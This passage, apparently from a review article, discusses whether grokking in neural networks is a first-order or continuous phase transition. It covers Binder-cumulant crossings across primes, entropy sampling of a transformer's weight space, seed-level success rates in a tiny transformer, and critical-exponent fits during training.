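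With d = 395 and n = 400, the student can learn the core feature without generalizing well. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.00001, the formulas give θ ≈ 0.92 but a test accuracy of only about 90%, because the noise weights have a large norm when n barely exceeds d. In the experiments, even this tiny weight decay kept the student below 95%. Without weight decay, the student reaches the target, with an extra delay of about ½ ln(n/(n − d)) time units. These numbers are rough because, with only five more examples than noise features, q varies by more than half its mean from one training set to the next.

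### Slow growth or escape

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near critical points, where flat directions in the loss slow training. They include Rubin and colleagues' first-order transition as an example, but flat directions are typical of continuous transitions. The delay at a first-order transition comes from a barrier that training must cross.

The two kinds of wait depend on size in different ways. In the weak-feature model, m grows at the rate εq − γ, and doubling both d and n leaves this rate unchanged. In the first-order example from the first section, with its transition at a = 1, the time to escape from m = 0 grows as exp(N·ridge):

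| Value of a | Height of the ridge | Factor for N = 200 | Factor for N = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.148 | 7·10¹² | 5·10²⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0.034 | 820 | 670,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.0081 | 5 | 25 |

Measuring the delay for several network and task sizes, scaled together and at the same distance from the threshold, would therefore separate the two causes. More training noise should also greatly shorten the delay if it comes from an escape, because the exponent in the escape time is inversely proportional to the noise strength, but should have much less effect if it comes from slow growth.

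A test at a single size needs less compute. One can save a network in the middle of its plateau and continue training it many times, changing only the random noise. Escape is memoryless, so the standard deviation of the remaining times is about equal to their mean, and the remaining times are no shorter for copies saved later. Under slow growth, all copies should generalize after similar times, and copies saved later should need less time. The training set should stay fixed because q and the separability of the data differ between training sets, which spreads the delays even without any ridge.

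Tracking a quantity such as θ during the plateau can also distinguish slow growth from a metastable state. In slow growth, θ rises exponentially, starting long before test accuracy changes. In a metastable state, it fluctuates around a fixed value until the escape begins. The difference can be hard to see in a large network if neurons escape one at a time, as in Rubin and colleagues' mixed phase, because their average then also rises gradually.

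Without noise in training, these tests can't distinguish the two kinds of transition, because no run crosses a ridge and the delay diverges at both. The final state still differs. Just past the threshold, the weak-feature student ends with θ near zero and a test accuracy barely above 50%, however long it trains, whereas the first-order system, once it leaves m = 0, goes all the way to m = 1.15.

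## Measurements of the transition in trained networks

The order of a transition can be determined from how a network's final state depends on the amount of training data. Bi and colleagues measured this dependence for one fixed transformer on modular addition. They checked, in order, whether the change sharpens with size, whether the curves for different sizes cross at one training fraction, whether the differences between seeds grow, and finally whether the transition looks first-order or continuous.

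The transformer had two layers of width 128 and trained for at most 40,000 steps on batches of 512 examples. A first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 15% to 80%, with 50 seeds per combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A second sweep of 3,300 runs covered training fractions from 36% to 46%, in steps of one percentage point, for six primes from 149 to 397. The prime p serves as the system size, since varying the width instead would also have changed the model.

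### The order parameter

To measure the order parameter, Bi and colleagues fed up to 7,600 unseen pairs into the trained network and recorded its activity just before the output layer, which is 128 numbers per pair. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these numbers give the variance of the activity along 128 perpendicular directions. The order parameter is

m = ln( variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others ).

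If all directions were equally strong, m would be ln(5/123) ≈ −3.2. m is 0 when the five strongest directions carry half of the variance and 4.6 when they carry 99%. A network that has learned the rule represents numbers with a few waves, so its activity is concentrated in a few directions and m is large. Counting the three strongest directions instead of five led to the same conclusions, but counting ten separated the two regimes less clearly.

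### Where the curves cross

For each prime and fraction, they then computed a number from the spread of m across the 50 seeds,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3·⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over seeds. Physicists call this the Binder cumulant. Near a continuous transition, theory predicts that U depends on the training fraction f and the size p only through the product (f − f_c)·p^(1/ν), where f_c is the critical fraction and ν a fixed exponent. At f = f_c the product is zero for every p, so the curves of U for all sizes should cross there. In a smooth crossover, they have no reason to share a crossing point.

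The curves crossed near f = 0.39 in the first sweep, with a spread of 0.057 between pairs of primes, and near 0.418 in the second, with a spread of 0.019. The crossing point did not drift significantly with size in either sweep. The first value is rough because the nearest fractions in that sweep were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50. Some pairs of curves crossed more than once, and Bi and colleagues kept only the crossings on the main branch. Subtraction and multiplication also gave shared crossings, at roughly 0.47 and 0.43.

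The limit of 40,000 steps complicates the comparison between sizes. At a fraction of 40%, a network with p = 53 goes through its training set about 18,000 times, and one with p = 397 only about 325 times. A run that is still on its plateau at step 40,000 counts as not having learned the rule. The crossing therefore gives the threshold for generalizing within 40,000 steps. With unlimited training, the threshold could be lower, possibly by different amounts for different primes.

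### Differences between seeds

The next test is whether the peak in the variance of m across seeds keeps growing with p or levels off. Bi and colleagues fitted the peak's height with a power law and with a saturating curve, A·(1 − e^(−bp)), which represents a smooth crossover. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so only accuracy affects the comparison. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. With one peak per prime, this means that the saturating curve's squared error was about 2.4 times that of the power law in the first sweep and 16 times in the second.

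This rejects the saturating curve fairly clearly, but it is weaker evidence against smooth crossovers in general. The saturating curve can't rise faster than proportionally to p, so the power law would also fit better than the saturating curve if the data came from a smooth crossover whose peak rises faster than that at first and levels off later. Bi and colleagues describe the curve as a simple null model and don't claim to have tested every alternative.

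The test also differs from the one used in physics, which multiplies the variance by the size of the system. Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so their quantity is the variance times a constant. If a network jumped between two states with fixed values of m, the variance would level off at a quarter of the squared gap between them. A textbook first-order transition could therefore also produce the saturating curve. The growth does show that, near the threshold, m varies more between seeds as p increases.

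### Signs of a first-order transition

The Binder cumulant can also give a hint about the order of the transition. If m follows a bell curve across seeds, U is never negative. It becomes negative when a minority of seeds has much larger values of m than the rest:

| Values of m among 50 seeds | U |
| --- | --- |
| all close to one nonzero value | 0.67 |
| bell curve around zero | 0 |
| 25 at zero, 25 at one other value | 0.33 |
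| 40 at zero, 10 at one other value | −0.67 |
| 49 on a bell curve around zero, one seed four standard deviations out | −0.59 |

At a first-order transition, a minority of this kind appears just before the new state takes over, and U dips below zero. In the first sweep, the minimum of U, extrapolated to infinite p, was 0.0006 ± 0.157, which weakly suggests a continuous transition. In the second sweep, the two largest primes had negative minima, and the extrapolation gave −0.67 ± 0.11.

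A first-order transition should also split the seeds into two groups, but Bi and colleagues found that the values of m formed a single peak at p = 307 and p = 397. They conclude that there is a transition but that its order is unresolved.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the seeds form two narrow groups, with a low and a high value of m that are both above zero. If the high value is about 4.2 times the low one, U reaches its minimum of −0.67 when only about 5% of the seeds, or two or three out of 50, are in the high group. One of the tests for two groups required both to be well populated, so it would miss such a split. The groups would be equal in size at a slightly larger training fraction, but that fraction could fall between two steps of the grid, which are 1,576 training pairs apart at p = 397. A single unusual seed can also make U negative, as the last row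 of the table shows. U also depends on where m is zero. Symmetry fixes this point in a magnet, but here it is the point where five directions happen to carry half of the variance.

A single peak across seeds also does not rule out the first-order transition that Rubin and colleagues calculated. In their mixed phase, the neurons within each network split into two groups, whereas Bi and colleagues' order parameter describes the network as a whole.

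### Sampling the entropy of a transformer

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked directly for a barrier between memorizing and generalizing. They estimated the entropy S(L, A), the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that have training loss L and test accuracy A. If memorizing and generalizing were separate phases, S at a low training loss would have two peaks, one at low and one at high accuracy, with a dip between them. The dip would be an entropy barrier, because a network that changes its accuracy in small steps would have to pass through intermediate accuracies that few weight settings have.

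Sampling weights at random wouldn't work, because volumes that differ by 100 in entropy differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, and the sampler would never visit the smaller one. The team used Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, which avoids this problem as follows:

1. Divide the plane of training loss (on a logarithmic scale) and test accuracy into small bins, and start with an estimate of S that is zero in each.
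2. Let the weights move like particles, with random kicks and friction.
3. Whenever the network is in a bin, raise the estimate there a little.
4. Let the slope of the estimate push the network toward bins with lower estimates, which it has visited less often.
5. Shrink the increments over time. When the network visits all bins equally often, the estimate equals the true S up to a constant.

The fourth step needs a slope, but accuracy changes in jumps, so they replaced accuracy with a smoothed version. They also confined the weights to a fixed range, because otherwise the volumes would be infinite.

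Their network was a one-layer transformer of width 128, trained on half of the 4,489 pairs for modulus 67. They sampled it for three rules, x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. This took 160 million updates in all, or about 16,000 GPU-hours at their figure of about 100 GPU-hours per million updates.

For the first two rules, ordinary training with the AdamW optimizer showed grokking, in which training loss first fell while test accuracy stayed low, and then accuracy rose at low training loss. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along this second stretch, and the accuracy with the highest entropy varied continuously with the training loss. They again found a single connected region of high entropy when they used test loss instead of test accuracy. They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition, contrary to Rubin and colleagues.

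The transformer never learned the third rule. Some states reached about 20% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing, but even the state of highest entropy did not generalize. So with half the table as training data, the rule takes up too little of this network's weight space to be the most probable solution, and the failure doesn't come from training getting stuck on the way to a more probable one.

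### The glass interpretation

If there is no barrier, something else must cause the delay. Zhang and colleagues compare it to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly solidifies before its molecules have arranged themselves, then relaxes very slowly toward a more stable state. In their analogy, training loss is the energy, and an optimizer that reduces it quickly leaves the network in an unusual region of weight space where it memorizes the training data. The gradients there are tiny, so the network moves slowly toward the much larger region where it generalizes.

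Two further experiments support this picture. In the first, they held the total norm of the weights at 30, which removes most of the delay. The training path then stayed close to the states of highest entropy, whereas in the grokking runs it had been far below them. In the second, they turned the sampling method into an optimizer, WanD, which uses only the training loss. It generalized on modular addition after about 2,000 steps, roughly as quickly as AdamW, but with hardly any delay between training and test accuracy. WanD is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalization, and they tested it only on arithmetic.

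The weight norm rose to about 175 during WanD's training, so a generalizing solution need not have small weights. This counts against using the norm alone to compare solutions, as Varma and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues propose entropy instead, because a solution that uses few neurons leaves the other weights free to vary and so takes up a larger volume of weight space. Their sampling directly measures this volume, which singular learning theory estimates through the learning coefficient.

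The analogy to a glass is less secure than the measurement, because other slow processes, such as the gradual growth of a weak feature in the classification models, also involve small gradients and no barrier. Distinguishing a glass from these would require testing for its more specific signatures, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

### What the missing barrier rules out

The result counts against one picture of grokking, in which the whole network sits in a metastable memorizing state and must cross a low-entropy region to generalize. Zhang and colleagues attribute this picture to Rubin and colleagues, but in the mean-field calculation the competing states belong to single neurons, and neither is a memorizing solution.

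A first-order transition of single neurons would not produce a dip in S(L, A). Suppose a network has 1,000 nearly independent neurons, each with one well at zero overlap with the teacher and others along the teacher, and each neuron has a 30% probability of being aligned. The number of aligned neurons follows a bell curve around 300 with a standard deviation of about 14. The distribution of any quantity that depends on this number, such as test accuracy, has a single peak, even though each neuron must cross a ridge to change wells. Sampling the weights of individual neurons would reveal the aligned and unaligned groups.

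Describing a network only by its training loss and test accuracy can also hide barriers, because two weight settings can match on both and still lie in different valleys. A dip in the entropy would prove that there is a bottleneck, but training may be blocked even without a dip. The sampling method can't show whether training would get stuck either, since it pushes the network out of any place where it lingers.

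Zhang and colleagues also sampled only one training fraction, 50%, which is above the crossing that Bi and colleagues found for a different transformer. In the first-order example from the first section, the ridge around m = 0 vanishes once the control parameter is far enough past the transition, so finding no ridge at one such point is compatible with a transition of either order. In addition, the continuity that Zhang and colleagues observed is in the training loss, so it doesn't show whether the most probable accuracy jumps as the training set grows. Repeating the sampling at several fractions around 40% could answer that.

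Other work reaches the opposite conclusion about barriers. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes first-order transitions in the strength of weight decay, and the metastable states that accompany them, in a simplified model that can be solved. Random noise from training on small batches eventually carries the network out, after a time τ that obeys

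ln τ ∝ B/η,

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. If the constant factor is 1, a wait of 1,000 steps becomes a wait of a million when the batch size doubles. The paper reproduces delayed generalization by deliberately trapping the model in a metastable state, and proposes varying the batch size, learning rate and depth as tests on standard grokking tasks.

### Success rates in a tiny transformer

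Results across seeds formed a single peak in Bi and colleagues' large networks but fell into two groups in a much smaller network. Ootani fine-tuned a transformer with 11,856 weights on arithmetic with moduli up to 10, and counted a run as a success if its best test accuracy reached 70%. Runs trained on less than a critical share of the possible inputs stayed near chance, while nearly all runs above that share approached perfect accuracy, with few in between.

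The critical share rose with the modulus. For a·b + c·d modulo 7, no seed succeeded when trained on 5% of the 10,000 inputs, and all three did with 10%. Modulo 10, no seed succeeded with 10%, and all five did with 40%. Changing the rule to (a + b)·(c + d) made little difference. The task a·b + c modulo M has only 1,000 inputs. With 60% of them used for training, all ten seeds succeeded for M up to 8, five for M = 9 and three for M = 10. With 30%, no seed succeeded for M = 5 but all ten did for M = 6, which breaks the pattern. Ootani suggests that moduli that divide 10 add structure to inputs made of the digits 0 to 9.

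These systems are too small to conclude that the two groups of outcomes are coexisting phases, although they look like it. *Equivalent-neighbor k-core percolation in two dimensions* (2026), which studies a different problem in statistical physics, treats a two-peaked distribution of the order parameter as a direct sign of a first-order transition. It also finds cases in which two peaks in small systems gradually merge into one as the system grows, as they would at a continuous transition. Ootani's moduli are among the smallest possible. Accuracy can also exaggerate the separation between the groups, as it does in linear regression.

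The thread-count test from the first section compared one processor thread with four on a + b modulo 10, which has only 100 possible inputs. Changing the thread count changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, 21 in one direction and 28 in the other, so the success rate stayed near a quarter (74 and 81 seeds). Moving from a CPU to a GPU, at a weight decay where most runs succeed, changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, with 86 successes on one and 85 on the other.

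The number of flips indicates how much the seed determines the outcome. If the change in rounding had redrawn every outcome independently, one would expect about 115 flips in the first comparison and 25 in the second. The first had far fewer, so the seed still mattered a great deal there. The second had 19, which is too close to 25 to tell whether the seed mattered. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed determined only which inputs the network trained on and their order. Bi and colleagues instead kept the training set fixed and varied the starting weights. Neither study measures both sources of variation together.

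Rates from ten seeds are also imprecise. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 69%. Ootani describes three conclusions from early runs that turned out to be wrong. He concluded that the network could not learn a·b + c·d modulo 10, because none of ten seeds had succeeded with 8% of the inputs. He also concluded that using more threads roughly halved the success rate, and that using a GPU did too, but both effects vanished when he compared runs with the same seeds.

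### Critical exponents in training time

Several papers from 2026 look for a phase transition during training, with the training set fixed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, trained 30 copies of Gromov's network on half of the addition table modulo 97. They treat the training epoch as the inverse temperature, weight decay as an external field and the total squared weight norm as the order parameter. They fit five critical exponents, which describe how quantities vary as power laws near a continuous transition.

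The exponents were obtained in two ways. The first method fits them directly to the training curves. The second, which physicists call the renormalization group, lines up the neurons so that strongly interacting ones are neighbours, merges them in pairs, and measures how the average interaction changes. It gives all five exponents from two growth rates. The two sets of exponents agree to within 1% to 10%.

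This agreement doesn't help decide whether the transition is first-order or continuous, because the formulas that link the exponents assume it is continuous. The fits take epoch 145, where test accuracy rises most steeply, as the critical epoch. The variance of the order parameter should peak there, but it peaks at epoch 118, and the exponent for the variance comes only from epochs 153 to 171.

Their runs do give evidence about the cause of the delay. All 30 reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, a range far too narrow for random escape from a metastable state. In another 350 runs with seven values of the modulus p, the relative spread in the time to reach 50% accuracy shrank roughly as p^(−0.7), whereas random escape would keep it near 1 at every p. So in this network, with this much data and very strong weight decay, generalization looks like steady growth.

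In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) places a network's weights on a random graph and assigns each weight its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The largest 10% of the gradient entries pass part of their value to their neighbours, and Wang counts how far the avalanche spreads. The size of the largest avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the number of weights, and D is 1 for random, unrelated gradients. In transformers trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 59, D was about 1.12 before generalization and 0.92 after it. In networks that learned the four cases of the exclusive-or function, D rose from below 1 to above it, but that task has no separate test set, so it can't show delayed generalization. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports an upward crossing, across eight network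 sizes.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses weight decay as the control parameter instead, and fits the time to generalize as a power of the distance from a critical weight decay. Its finite-size test used networks with 0.82, 19 and 85 million weights at three strengths of weight decay, and the paper describes this test as underpowered.

A sharp change over time doesn't require a phase transition. Suppose a feature's strength starts at θ₀ and follows a logistic curve with growth rate r, as in the weak-feature classifier. It takes about ln(1/θ₀)/r to reach one half and about 4.4/r to climb from 10% to 90%. The climb lasts 0.96 times as long as the time to reach one half when θ₀ = 0.01, but only 0.48 times as long when θ₀ = 0.0001. If larger networks start with a smaller θ₀, their curves therefore become sharper with size when plotted against relative time, although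 the final state hasn't changed.

A single run also can't show whether the transition in the amount of data is first-order or continuous, because the two differ in how the final state changes as the amount of data approaches the threshold. In the first-order example from the first section, m ends at 1.20 for a = −0.5 and at 1.16 for a = −0.02. In the continuous example with b = 1, it ends at 0.5 and 0.1 for the same values of a. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on 50% of the table and Wang on 80%, so each measured the final state at only one amount of data.
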